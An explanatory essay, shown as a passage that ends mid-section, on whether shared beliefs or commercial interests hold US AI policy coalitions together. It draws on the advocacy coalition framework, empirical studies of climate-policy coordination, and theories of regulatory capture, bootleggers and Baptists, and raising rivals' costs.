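# Shared beliefs or commercial interests: what holds AI policy coalitions together

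## What a policy coalition is and what might hold it together

An advocacy coalition is a set of organisations and people who share beliefs about a policy problem and coordinate over time to shape policy on it. The term comes from the advocacy coalition framework, a political science theory that scholars have used since the 1980s to explain how public policy changes. A coalition can include legislators, agency officials, lobbyists, academics and journalists, and it need not have a name, an office or a list of members. In this literature, coordination means that members adjust their political action to one another's. It can be as strong as jointly planning a campaign or as weak as following an ally's public positions.

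Companies that build AI and groups that warn about its dangers have supported some of the same American bills and fought each other over others. Under the framework, allies work together because they see the problem the same way. The rival explanation is that they profit from a rule, or that it costs them less than the alternative would. Either motive can lead the same groups to sign the same letter, so telling the two apart requires defining terms carefully.

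### Where the framework came from

Paul Sabatier, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, set out the framework in 1988 and expanded it with Hank Jenkins-Smith in a 1993 book. It grew out of his study of implementation, meaning what happens to a law after it passes, and his dissatisfaction with textbooks that divided policymaking into agenda setting, formulation, implementation and evaluation. In *From Policy Implementation to Policy Change*, Sabatier (2005) recalled three problems with this scheme. It didn't explain what drives events within a stage or from one stage to the next. Its order was often wrong, because officials who apply a vague statute are still making policy. It also suited a field with one big law, whereas most fields have many laws and programmes running at once, at several levels of government, with none dominant.

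Researchers who followed a programme for only four or five years also tended to judge it too early. American compensatory education and the French university institutes of technology both looked like failures at first, but rather better after their supporters had spent a decade learning from mistakes. Sabatier therefore wanted to explain why policy in a field changes, or fails to change, over ten or twenty years while many public and private organisations try to move it in different directions.

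Nobody can track every agency, firm and campaigner separately over those two decades, so researchers have to sort them into a manageable number of groups. Sabatier considered several ways of sorting and settled on belief as the most useful. What began partly as a way to keep the data manageable then became part of the definition. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define a coalition by shared beliefs of a certain kind and non-trivial coordination. This definition guarantees that the members of an advocacy coalition agree with one another, so their agreement is not a finding. To test whether shared beliefs and coordination go together, a researcher has to measure them separately. Later scholars have done this to study belief homophily, the tendency of political actors to coordinate with those who think as they do.

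Coalitions compete within what Sabatier called a policy subsystem, which is made up of everyone who actively tries to influence policy on one topic in one territory. Some subsystems sit inside others, as California's AI policy sits inside American AI policy. Subsystems also overlap, and the rules on exporting advanced chips belong at least as much to trade and national security as to AI. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, empirical studies have regularly found between one and five coalitions in a subsystem, sometimes with a single dominant one that faces hardly any organised opposition. The framework is still in active use, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven new case studies and proposals for revising it.

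### Three tiers of belief

Only some shared beliefs make people allies. Sabatier sorted the beliefs of people who work on policy into three tiers, from broadest to narrowest.

Deep core beliefs are general assumptions about human nature, how to rank values such as liberty and equality, and what governments should do or leave to markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and seldom give them up. One example is the belief that government should leave private companies alone until they have done demonstrable harm. Someone who holds it will apply it to AI developers as well as to banks and drug companies.

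A policy core belief is a basic conviction about how serious a problem is in one policy field, what causes it, and who should act. In AI policy, one such belief is that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, that competition between developers makes this more likely, and that government should set limits because developers will not. An opponent might believe that catastrophic harms are speculative, that slow adoption is the bigger danger, and that companies know their own systems well enough to manage them.

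Secondary aspects are narrower preferences about means, such as how often an outside auditor should inspect a developer or how many days a company should have to report a serious incident. Two people who agree that developers need outside oversight can disagree about both and settle their differences quickly.

Frontier bills, which put safety, disclosure or audit duties on developers of the most capable AI models, usually involve more than one tier of belief. Whether a duty should exist concerns the policy core, while its deadlines and thresholds are secondary. Whether states or Washington should regulate AI can also be a core question, though it sounds procedural. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, gave the proper distribution of authority among levels of government as an example of a core belief. A fight over federal preemption, meaning national law that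 overrides state law on the same matter, can therefore be a clash of basic convictions. It can also be an argument about the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, and the same lobbyist may make both cases.

Policy core beliefs, the middle tier, are best suited to holding a coalition together because they cover the whole field and are hard to change. Allies who share them have the same reason to work together on the next bill as on this one, and they can compromise with each other on details without feeling that they have surrendered anything. Deep core beliefs are too remote from particular decisions to predict a common position in a given field. In Sabatier's own example, American conservatives generally prefer market solutions, but many of them accept state-funded mass higher education. Secondary aspects are too narrow, and people revise them on modest evidence, so allies who agree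 only on a reporting deadline have no reason to stay together once that clause is settled.

Sabatier later called these beliefs the fundamental "glue" of coalitions. *Advocacy Coalitions*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, illustrates the phrase with American gun politics. After a mass shooting, gun-control groups blame the easy availability of weapons, while gun-rights groups point to mental health, parenting or violent video games. Each side attributes the same event to the cause it already believed in, and so finds support for the remedy it already wanted.

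Sabatier assumed that people have limited capacity to process information, accept evidence that fits their beliefs while screening out much of the rest, and remember defeats longer than victories. Together these tendencies produce what the literature calls the devil shift, in which people in a political conflict come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are. As a result, people increasingly trust members of their own coalition and distrust those in others. This is partly why Sabatier expected allies and opponents to stay much the same for a decade or so.

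### Payoffs as the rival bond

On the rival view, allies need not agree about the problem. A firm supports or opposes a rule according to its commercial interest, meaning what it expects to gain or lose in revenue, cost or market position compared with what would happen without the rule. A company may therefore back a mild rule that costs it money if it thinks the likely alternative is a harsher or more fragmented set of rules, which is known as hedging. Firms with the same interest in a rule will work together, and they may also work with campaigners whose view of AI they do not share. This is an alliance of convenience, in which actors coordinate on a measure although their policy core beliefs differ. Campaigners can benefit too. A small nonprofit gains credibility with business-minded legislators when a large developer endorses its bill, and it may value the endorsement without caring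 much about the developer's reasons.

Sabatier did not deny any of this. He treated the balance between self-interest and concern for the common good as something to find out case by case, rather than assuming, as economists' models often do, that everyone always pursues self-interest. Critics still complained early on that he had neglected interests. Sabatier acknowledged the complaint in print in 1991, three years after the framework appeared, and it has persisted. In a conference abstract on Canadian climate policy, published by the International Public Policy Association, David Blair singled out as a central assumption of the framework that coalitions form around shared policy core beliefs and not primarily around overlapping interests. The association's own introduction to the framework notes that some scholars now include shared interests, trust and resources among the things that bring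 coalitions together.

Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) reached a similar position in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, a literature review. They started from 742 papers that mention advocacy coalitions, narrowed these to 45 documents that deal with coordination, and looked for factors reported to help or hinder it. Shared beliefs remained essential, but trust and access to resources also mattered. These findings give belief a less dominant role than the early version did, but they hardly confirm the payoff view, because trust is not a payoff and people often trust those who share their beliefs.

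Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* that young policy fields may not behave like the mature ones on which most of the research rests. They define a young field as one with a new issue on the agenda, little or no policy in place, and uncertainty about which level of government is responsible. Studying shale gas, food waste and antimicrobial resistance in Switzerland, they expected beliefs to be fluid and loosely connected, and preferences about means to shape coordination at least as much as policy core beliefs do. They also expected actors to coordinate across belief groups as readily as within them. American AI policy fits their definition of a young field in part, since states have begun to legislate but who should be in charge is still in dispute. If their expectations carry over to AI, some of today's alliances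 are alliances of convenience because the participants have not yet worked out what they believe.

### Groups that serve a cause and groups that serve an income

Researchers in this tradition distinguish purposive groups, which exist to advance a cause, from material groups, which exist to protect or raise their members' income. An environmental charity is purposive and a trade association is material. Weible and Nohrstedt list among the framework's hypotheses that leaders of purposive groups have less freedom in the beliefs and positions they express than leaders of material groups do. The likely reason is that the leaders answer to people with different motives. People join or fund a purposive group because of what it stands for, and they may leave if its director softens its position. A company's shareholders mostly want returns, so its chief executive can drop a position that is no longer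 profitable without losing their support.

If that is right, a safety group's public position is a fairly good guide to what its leaders believe, while a company's position is a weaker one. A company's stated reasons may still be true. Executives hold policy core beliefs too, and some of a firm's beliefs about a rule concern its own short-term benefit. Researchers call these material beliefs.

Some AI organisations are also hard to classify as driven by either belief or commercial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Both companies say their mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and both have employees who joined for that reason. Critics reply that investors who have put in billions of dollars expect to be repaid regardless of the charter. The legal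 form does not settle the argument, because it permits directors to act on either motive. Safety groups have material concerns too, since they have payrolls to meet and donors whose priorities can change.

### Forming, lasting and winning

Weible and Nohrstedt treat the formation of coalitions, the stability of their membership and change in policy as separate subjects, though arguments about AI coalitions often conflate them. Separating them makes sense because the reason a coalition forms may not be the reason it lasts. Two groups may come together because one bill threatens both of them, then stay together because their staffs have learned to trust each other, or because one now depends on the other's money.

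Whether a coalition wins depends heavily on its resources, which Weible and Nohrstedt say include legal authority, public opinion, information, money, skilful leadership and supporters who will turn out. A closely knit alliance can lose to a loose one with more money, and an election or an accident can let a coalition win without doing anything new. Whether a bill passes is therefore poor evidence of what held its supporters together. The text of a law can also be a poor guide to their motives. The framework treats policies as translations of the winners' beliefs, but a statute that emerged from bargaining may match nobody's beliefs very well. Who joined, on what terms, and who stayed when the terms changed are much better evidence.

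### The organisations in AI policy

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models, and bills on frontier AI put duties on them directly. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run those models. Chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors used in the data centres, and export rules limit which foreign customers they may sell to. Venture investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz, own stakes in young AI companies and profit when those companies grow. Safety groups, such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety, are nonprofits, funded largely by donors, that research the dangers of AI or campaign about them.

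Three of the largest companies play several of these roles. Google builds its own frontier models, rents out computing capacity, designs its own AI chips and holds a stake in Anthropic, a direct competitor. Amazon also has a cloud business, its own chips and models, and a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft has the same mix, and its best-known stake is in OpenAI. A rule that raises costs for developers affects each of these companies as a developer, as a supplier to other developers and as an investor in one of them, and it may help the company in one role while hurting it in another. Anyone who attributes Google's support for or opposition to a measure to commercial interest therefore needs to specify which of its businesses stood to gain.

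## How shared beliefs lead groups to coordinate

Organisations can agree about AI without working together. If shared beliefs hold coalitions together, they must make joint action easier or more worthwhile, and the advocacy coalition framework proposes how they do this. Political scientists have tested that proposal mainly on climate and environmental policy, by finding out what organisations believe and whom they work with. They studied ministries, industry associations and environmental campaigners, so their evidence applies to AI policy only by analogy.

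### From agreement to joint action

Potential allies first have to find each other, and Wesche and colleagues noted in their review that an event often brings them together. After an oil spill off Santa Barbara at the end of the 1960s, coastal residents and environmental groups that had rarely dealt with one another began to coordinate against further offshore drilling. Shared beliefs also make allies easier to find, because organisations express their policy core beliefs in testimony, open letters and comments on draft rules. A safety group that wants help with a frontier bill can use these to learn which organisations are likely to want the same thing.

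Agreement also makes a partner easier to trust. Allies have to show each other drafts, admit which clauses they would give up and split the work of lobbying. An organisation that wants the same outcome has less to gain by leaking a fallback position or trading it away. It also needs less monitoring, because a member that cares about the result for its own sake is less tempted to leave the lobbying to others or strike a separate deal with the bill's sponsor.

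The devil shift strengthens these bonds. A group that overestimates its opponents' power will doubt that it can win alone, and one that overestimates their malice will see little point in negotiating with them. Both errors make existing allies more valuable. *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration* (Karimo, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) discusses a related idea called avoidance bias, which is that differences in belief may discourage organisations from working together more than similarities encourage it. In theory, even a small avoidance bias can split a network into nearly separate camps. An AI company and a safety group might then fail to coordinate on a bill that both would like, because each suspects the other's motives.

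In a study of American fracking policy that Karimo and colleagues cite, most organisations still had some communication with groups they distrusted, to watch them, change their minds or discourage them. Only public agencies and legal organisations reported collaborating with such groups, as a way of staying neutral.

Which beliefs matter depends on what people in the field are arguing about, because nobody needs allies to defend a position that everyone accepts. Karimo and colleagues tested this on climate policy by surveying the main organisations in 11 countries and picking out the ten statements on which answers varied most. Agreement on those statements predicted long-term collaboration in ten countries. Agreement on general policy beliefs also predicted it in ten, and agreement on policy instruments in eight. The divisive statements had a modest advantage, as they were the strongest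 of the three predictors in five countries.

Few of these organisations disputed that climate change was happening, so that belief did little to distinguish the camps. Nuclear power, by contrast, was among the ten most divisive topics in nine of the 11 countries. In AI policy, nearly every organisation says it wants AI to be safe, so a shared commitment to safety is weak evidence of a bond between them. Agreement on a contested question, such as whether states should be free to regulate developers, is much better evidence.

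### The costs that agreement does not pay

In *Policy making and collective action*, Schlager (1995) objected that the framework explained in detail what coalition members believed but hardly touched on how they came to act together. One of her examples was a study of offshore oil leasing in the United States from 1969 to 1986. The study identified two opposed coalitions, environmental groups and oil companies, from the beliefs their members expressed. It then attributed shifts in the federal agencies' position to the oil crises of the 1970s and the Carter presidency. That explanation did not require the members of either coalition to have acted together.

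Acting together takes effort and money even when people agree. Potential allies have to settle which policy to pursue, and different versions of a policy leave different members better off. Two AI developers may both think that government should require outside audits, yet disagree about how large a developer must be before the requirement applies, because one of them would fall below the threshold. Allies also have to choose a strategy and divide the work and expense. Running a joint association with its own research staff takes more of both than agreeing on a lobbying message. Each member also needs some assurance that the others will contribute what they promised. Schlager added that a legislator, a journalist, an academic and the director of a trade association answer to different people, which may make it harder for them to cooperate even if they share beliefs.

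To fill the gap, Schlager drew on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources without a central authority. Schlager proposed that people who share beliefs are more likely to start acting together if they deal with each other repeatedly, can easily learn about each other, and think the proposed policy treats each of them fairly. She expected coalitions to last longer if the main beneficiaries are members, if members' benefits are related to their contributions, and if members monitor one another. None of these conditions is a belief about the policy problem, and those for a lasting coalition look much like the terms of a business partnership.

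Schlager meant her conditions to add to the framework, and she did not conclude that payoffs explain everything. She pointed to experiments with a game in which each player did best by contributing nothing to the group. Groups in which every player had promised to cooperate contributed substantially more than groups in which some had not, even though the promises did not change anyone's payoff. She also conceded that the problems of collective action are "not nearly as daunting" for people who share beliefs.

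Sabatier took up part of the challenge himself. In *Shared Beliefs and Imposed Interdependencies as Determinants of Ally Networks*, Zafonte and Sabatier (1998) added the idea of imposed interdependence, in which outside circumstances tie organisations' activities together whether or not the organisations agree. They asked whether such ties alter the link between beliefs and coordination, and which kinds of belief are the main "glue". They also allowed for weak coordination, which agreement may well be enough to produce because it needs no budget and hardly any monitoring. The devil shift also helps explain coordination, since groups that fear their opponents will accept greater burdens to avoid losing. These replies explain undemanding alliances, such as two groups signing the same letter, better than demanding ones, such as a campaign that one group has to fund for years.

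Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) report in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* that many scholars responded to Schlager's criticism by testing whether organisations that agree also coordinate. Numerous studies have since found that they do, though with exceptions of the kind she had in mind. Wesche and colleagues report that organisations in Sweden widely opposed the expansion of fracking but formed only scattered clusters rather than a single coalition.

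### Swiss climate policy from 2004 to 2022

Allies may come to share beliefs after they start working together, because organisations that cooperate exchange evidence and arguments. A survey taken once cannot distinguish this from like-minded organisations seeking each other out. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, tried to separate the two using three waves of data on Swiss climate policy.

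In surveys from 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2021–22, political parties, businesses, campaign groups and research bodies named their close collaboration partners. The researchers measured beliefs separately, from the organisations' written submissions to government consultations on climate laws. They coded seven policy core beliefs, such as how serious the problem is and how far the state should intervene, and four to eight secondary aspects per wave, such as whether to put a carbon levy on motor fuels. Two organisations counted as sharing beliefs if they were among the most similar quarter of pairs in that wave. Altogether 79 organisations appeared at least once, but each survey covered at most 47 of them and each consultation at most 35.

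Their model treats the time between waves as a long series of small steps. At each step, one organisation can start a tie, drop one or change nothing, and a parallel series of steps changes who shares beliefs with whom. The software simulates this process many times and adjusts the coefficients until the simulated networks resemble the real ones. A positive coefficient means organisations favoured that kind of change, after allowing for everything else in the model. Because each network can affect the other at every step, the researchers could estimate both directions of influence at once.

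The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so each one can be interpreted by raising e (about 2.718) to that power. The main estimate, 1.131, becomes 3.1, which means an organisation choosing between two otherwise identical partners was about three times as likely to start working with the one that shared its beliefs. The standard error of 0.374 gives a plausible range of very roughly one and a half to six and a half times. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the coefficient is at least about twice its standard error.

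| Influence in Kammerer and Ingold's final models | Coefficient | Standard error | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs of both kinds on coordination | 1.131 | 0.374 | 3.1 |
| Shared policy core beliefs on coordination | 1.176 | 0.463 | 3.2 |
| Shared secondary aspects on coordination | 1.380 | 0.365 | 4.0 |
| Coordination on shared beliefs, indirectly | 0.235 | 0.067 | 1.3 |
| Same type of organisation on coordination | 0.318 | 0.214 | 1.4 (not significant) |
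| Same type of organisation on shared beliefs | 0.307 | 0.156 | 1.4 |

Coordination affected beliefs only indirectly. The direct effect of working together on whether two organisations shared beliefs was indistinguishable from zero (coefficient −0.470, standard error 0.656), and Kammerer and Ingold dropped it from the final model partly because it caused technical problems. In the indirect effect shown in the table, if A worked with B, and B shared beliefs with C, then A was more likely to come to share beliefs with C. This looks more like an organisation settling into a camp than one partner persuading another. Kammerer and Ingold reasonably conclude that beliefs and coordination reinforce each other, although the evidence that beliefs lead to coordination is stronger. The indirect effect leaves open the possibility that partners in an alliance of convenience, who start out with different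 beliefs, will gradually adopt those of their new camp.

In Switzerland, policy core beliefs mattered no more than secondary aspects, although the framework predicts that they should matter clearly more. The estimate for secondary aspects was higher (1.380 against 1.176), but the gap is smaller than either standard error, so it doesn't show that details matter more than convictions. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that shared convictions start a relationship and that agreement on details then sustains it. That may be right, but they estimated the two effects in separate models, and neither model tests the order.

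Alliances changed considerably between surveys. Of the ties that appeared in either the first or second survey, only 10% appeared in both. The overlap between the second and third surveys was 36%. For shared beliefs, the figures were 27% and 37%. There was much more turnover in the first interval, even though it lasted only about six years and the second about eleven. Some of this may reflect changes in who answered the survey, but the results still don't fit well with Sabatier's expectation that allies stay much the same for about a decade.

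### Whether interests work through beliefs

Kammerer and Ingold also recorded whether two organisations were of the same type: business, energy, civil society, science or political party. Type is a crude proxy for interest, on the assumption that two energy companies have more interests in common than an energy company and a university. With only basic controls, organisations of the same type were significantly more likely to coordinate, with a coefficient of 0.415. In the final model, which accounts for shared beliefs, the coefficient fell to 0.318 and was no longer significant. Being of the same type still predicted shared beliefs.

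Interests may work through beliefs. A company that earns its money from oil may sincerely come to believe, partly because of that revenue, that climate policy threatens prosperity, and then ally with others who believe the same. The data are compatible with this but don't establish it. The coefficients for type in the last two rows of the table are almost the same size and differ mainly in precision, so the difference between a significant and a non-significant result means less than it seems to. Part of the fall from 0.415 also came before the researchers added beliefs to the model, when they allowed for the tendency of partners' partners to become partners.

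In separate models for each tier of belief, organisations of the same type tended to share policy core beliefs, though this result was borderline, and showed no tendency to share secondary aspects. If type captured what a particular rule was worth to its members, one would expect the opposite, since the financial stakes lie mainly in secondary aspects such as levies and exemptions. The categories may be too broad. In AI policy, "business" would include both chipmakers and frontier developers, although a limit on chip exports affects their revenues quite differently.

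### Majoritarian and consensus democracies

Switzerland is a hard test for belief homophily because its institutions encourage opponents to bargain with each other. Finding homophily there suggests that it is fairly robust, but its strength seems to vary with the political system. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries, using surveys of 551 organisations from 2010 to 2016. They placed each country on a scale from majoritarian democracy, where a single party can usually govern alone, to consensus democracy, where several parties share power and major changes need broad agreement.

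On the ten most divisive climate statements, the typical gap between an organisation's answers and its partners' answers averaged just under one point on a five-point scale. It was 0.78 in South Korea, the most majoritarian of the nine countries, and 1.15 in Finland, the most consensual. Across the sample, organisations in more majoritarian countries kept more to partners who agreed with them. This is partly because organisations in consensus democracies have more partners, and a longer list tends to include more that disagree. Finnish organisations had 18 partners on average, and South Korean ones had about seven.

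The sample includes only nine countries, and the pattern depends heavily on a few of them. Removing either Finland or South Korea weakens the effect. Japan counts as a consensus democracy but had the smallest gap, possibly because the survey took place a year after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when energy policy was unusually divisive.

Satoh and colleagues did not include the United States in their sample, and they describe it as a hybrid of majoritarian and consensus democracy. Its two-party system and many competing lobbies are majoritarian, while its federal structure, strong second chamber and powerful courts are typical of consensus democracies. Their result depends on the majoritarian features. A separate score for federalism and related institutions did not correlate with anything they measured. On that basis, American alliances should follow beliefs fairly closely.

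However, Schlager, drawing on the political scientist Terry Moe, argued that where several institutions can each block a law, a coalition is seldom strong enough to pass what it wants and often has to compromise with its opponents. So alliances may follow beliefs more closely in a state where one party dominates, such as California, than in Congress, where a bill usually needs votes from both parties. This is a guess, since Satoh and colleagues compared countries, not levels of government.

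They also found some sign that organisations in majoritarian countries seek out influential partners, though the result was not statistically significant in their full model. Influential partners often hold different beliefs, so seeking them out weakens the tendency to coordinate with like-minded organisations. For example, an American safety group might seek out a large AI developer simply because legislators listen to it.

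### When trust, influence and resources matter more

Influence had a clearer effect in the 11-country study. Karimo and colleagues found that organisations in every country tended to collaborate with those they considered influential, even after the researchers accounted for shared beliefs. They read this as support for resource dependence, in which one actor needs something another controls, here access to decision-makers. Kammerer and Ingold found no such effect in Switzerland, where the coefficient for perceived influence was practically zero.

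Other resources also seem to help. Wesche and colleagues found several studies that looked at money, expertise or access to powerful people, and all but one concluded that these resources helped explain who worked with whom. The studies that compared resources directly with shared beliefs ranked resources second. The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Some researchers think trust comes before coordination, and others think coordination produces it. In one study in the review, trusted go-betweens brought organisations together even though the organisations did not particularly seek partners who agreed with them.

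Shared beliefs had no significant influence on who coordinated in regional land-use and transport planning in California. In American fish-farming partnerships set up by legislation, where conflict was mild, public agencies and private groups worked together despite different beliefs because they all wanted the industry to develop. Several researchers now think that groups favor partners who share their beliefs mainly in heated disputes, where cooperating with the other side looks like surrender. The fights over frontier bills and federal preemption are probably heated enough, although the studies give no clear threshold.

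The results are also weaker in new policy fields. Ingold and colleagues sorted the organisations in each of their three Swiss cases into two groups by belief and counted what share of the possible ties existed within and between them. On antimicrobial resistance, five organisations that opposed market regulation had 24% of the possible ties to the larger group, while members of the larger group had only 16% of the possible ties to each other. Policy core beliefs were also a poor guide to preferences about means. In the shale gas case, six organisations stood apart on policy core beliefs and four stood apart on regulation, but no organisation did both. These are simple counts in small groups, with no comparison to an established field, so they cannot show that novelty was the cause. They still make it risky to infer that two organisations share an outlook because they cooperate on AI.

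None of these studies measures how much a firm would gain or lose from a rule. The researchers recorded an organisation's type, its reputation for influence or its access to money, but not how a carbon levy would affect its profits or whether a competitor would have to pay more. They also can't be sure that stated beliefs are sincere. Kammerer and Ingold acknowledge that organisations may word their consultation statements strategically because they know that officials will read them. A fuel importer that opposes a levy because it would lose money can argue that the levy would not work, and researchers would code its position the same way as that of a critic who believes the argument. If commercial interests shape the positions that firms express, these models will count some of the coordination those interests produced as an effect of shared beliefs.

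## How commercial interests lead firms to back regulation

Economists who study regulation tend to focus more on what a rule is worth to the firms it affects than on the reasons people give for it. Since the 1970s, they and some political scientists have described four ways a firm can benefit from regulation: capturing the regulator, sharing a goal with a moral cause, raising its rivals' costs, and accepting a mild rule to avoid a worse one. Each of these explanations fits some cases well and others poorly.

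### What an industry can get from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the boldest version of the argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it then operates mainly for their benefit. People now call this "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used that phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

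Stigler reasoned that the state, unlike any company, has the legal power to force people to do things. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. If it gets cash, new firms will enter the industry to claim a share. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to split it with every newcomer. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

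He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (and so competed less with trucks), and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' interests seem to have affected the rules, but so did farmers' interests and the state of the roads, so the results fall short of showing that one industry controlled its regulator.

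An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists further problems with Stigler's theory. Stigler wrote of "the industry" as if it had a single interest, but firms in the same industry often fight each other over a rule. His theory also does not easily explain why the United States scrapped much of its control over entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications in the 1970s and early 1980s. Nor does it easily explain the extensive consumer and environmental regulation of the 1970s, which few companies had asked for.

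In AI policy, capture is easiest to imagine where companies would help run the regulator. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, discussed such a plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in July 2026 (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Google wants an industry-based Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, supervised by a federal agency and modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Existing law would cover less capable systems. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the plan lets Google help decide which harms count as AI problems.

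Ball (2025) makes a respectable case for private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a conventional agency is unlikely to adapt fast enough to AI. He proposes that government license competing private bodies to oversee developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. That protection is worth money, so a company could favour the scheme because it agrees with Ball, because it wants the protection, or for both reasons.

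### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, another economist, went to work for the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, reviewing proposed federal regulations. He tried to get rid of costly rules and expected companies to welcome this, but some of their representatives were afraid he would succeed.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain why firms back regulation. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Regulators were content too, since a blanket closing rule is easy to enforce. Yandle thought firms gained most from regulation when the "solution" to a widespread public concern also moved money to them.

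The Baptists and the bootleggers are hardly allies, since they can lobby for the same law without ever meeting or adjusting their plans to each other's. The same may be true of a safety group and an AI company that back the same bill, even if both appear on the same list of supporters.

The comparison fits AI developers poorly in one respect. A Sunday closing law puts no burden on a bootlegger, whereas a developer that backs a frontier bill takes on duties of its own. A company that sells safety audits would be a closer match, because the bill would bring it customers. The label is also too easy to apply in hindsight, since almost any rule leaves some firm better off. Finding that firm doesn't prove that it pushed for the rule or that the rule would have failed without it. Yandle himself later called the idea "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though by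 then other scholars had used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

### The campaign for low-sulfur gasoline

An American campaign of the late 1990s comes closer to Yandle's model. Sulfur in gasoline damages catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, and in March 1998 the car companies petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require low-sulfur fuel. In an interview recorded in *Advocate Summary* (2000), Frank O'Donnell, who ran a small campaign group called the Clean Air Trust, said the EPA was thinking of lowering the limit from 300 parts per million to perhaps 150. The campaigners wanted about 30, as in California, and they got it in December 1999.

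O'Donnell's partners were the association of state and local pollution officials, the American Lung Association, the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the consumer group US PIRG and a maker of emission controls. The car companies were eager to join, but he turned them away because, he said, "we did not want to be their front on this", and because his group had other disputes with them. They came to the press conference anyway. The car companies' trade associations appear on his list of major supporters, and he called the relationship "an unusual and an uneasy alliance".

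Most of the cost fell on people outside the campaign. Refiners had to remove the sulfur, which O'Donnell thought mattered little to the largest oil companies but a good deal to smaller refiners in the West. Those smaller refiners won a slower phase-in. Motorists would pay about five cents more per gallon, at a time when prices were very low. The EPA issued the fuel rule together with tighter exhaust limits for carmakers, but refiners would pay for the cleaner fuel that made those limits easier to meet.

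The carmakers said, correctly, that cleaner fuel would make engines run cleaner and help meet air-quality goals. They also worried that customers whose converters failed would sue them, and they wanted to sell more diesel vehicles, which would require similar rules for diesel fuel. O'Donnell, a campaigner who distrusted the carmakers, suspected that at first they didn't want a regulation at all and only hoped to be able to blame the fuel if they missed their own targets.

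Some of the campaigners had mixed motives too. State officials had to meet federal air standards, and the more pollution cleaner fuel removed, the less they had to make local dry cleaners cut. The Lung Association and US PIRG came to the first press conference mainly because they already worked with O'Donnell. An environmentalist in New York, who wanted to replace gasoline altogether, accused the campaign of selling out to the car companies.

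### Raising rivals' costs

The carmakers gained from a cost that fell largely on another industry, but a firm can also gain from a cost on its own industry if that cost hurts its competitors more. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman published the first formal model of this in 1983.

In predatory pricing, the older idea, a firm sells at a loss until its competitors close, then raises its prices. This is risky because the losses come first and the competitors may not close. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately. A competitor whose unit costs rise will usually sell less and charge more, which allows the first firm to charge more too. If the first firm's price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, it earns more on each sale and gains overall as long as it doesn't lose too many customers. In an early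 example from American mining, an industry-wide wage agreement raised every company's costs, but it did more harm to smaller companies that relied on labour than to large ones that relied on machines.

Regulation can work like that wage agreement. *Federal Climate Policy Successes* (Karapin and Vogel, 2023) cites research finding that firms backing a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions would have adjusted more easily than their competitors. Such advantages explained less in the two industries the paper itself studies. Carmakers usually took the same position as one another on regulation, and appliance manufacturers always did, whereas competitors would not normally support a rule that a firm wanted in order to hurt them.

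Salop and Scheffman wrote about variable costs, which rise with every unit a firm sells, but many of the duties in frontier bills are closer to fixed costs. Writing a safety framework costs roughly the same whether a developer has ten thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost gives competitors little reason to raise their prices, so it helps an established firm mainly when the cost is large enough to drive a competitor out or keep a new one from entering.

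### Are safety rules a moat?

Critics of frontier bills often claim that safety rules protect large developers from competition, because they can afford lawyers and testers and start-ups can't. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman that give this claim some support. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the cost of complying with the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm. A safety rule can therefore protect large firms even if everyone who supported it was sincere.

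The strength of the charge depends on which companies a law covers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that complying with a frontier law costs $10 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year, 2% for one with $500 million, and 20% for a start-up with $50 million, which could well put the start-up out of business. If the law covered all three, the critics would have a strong case.

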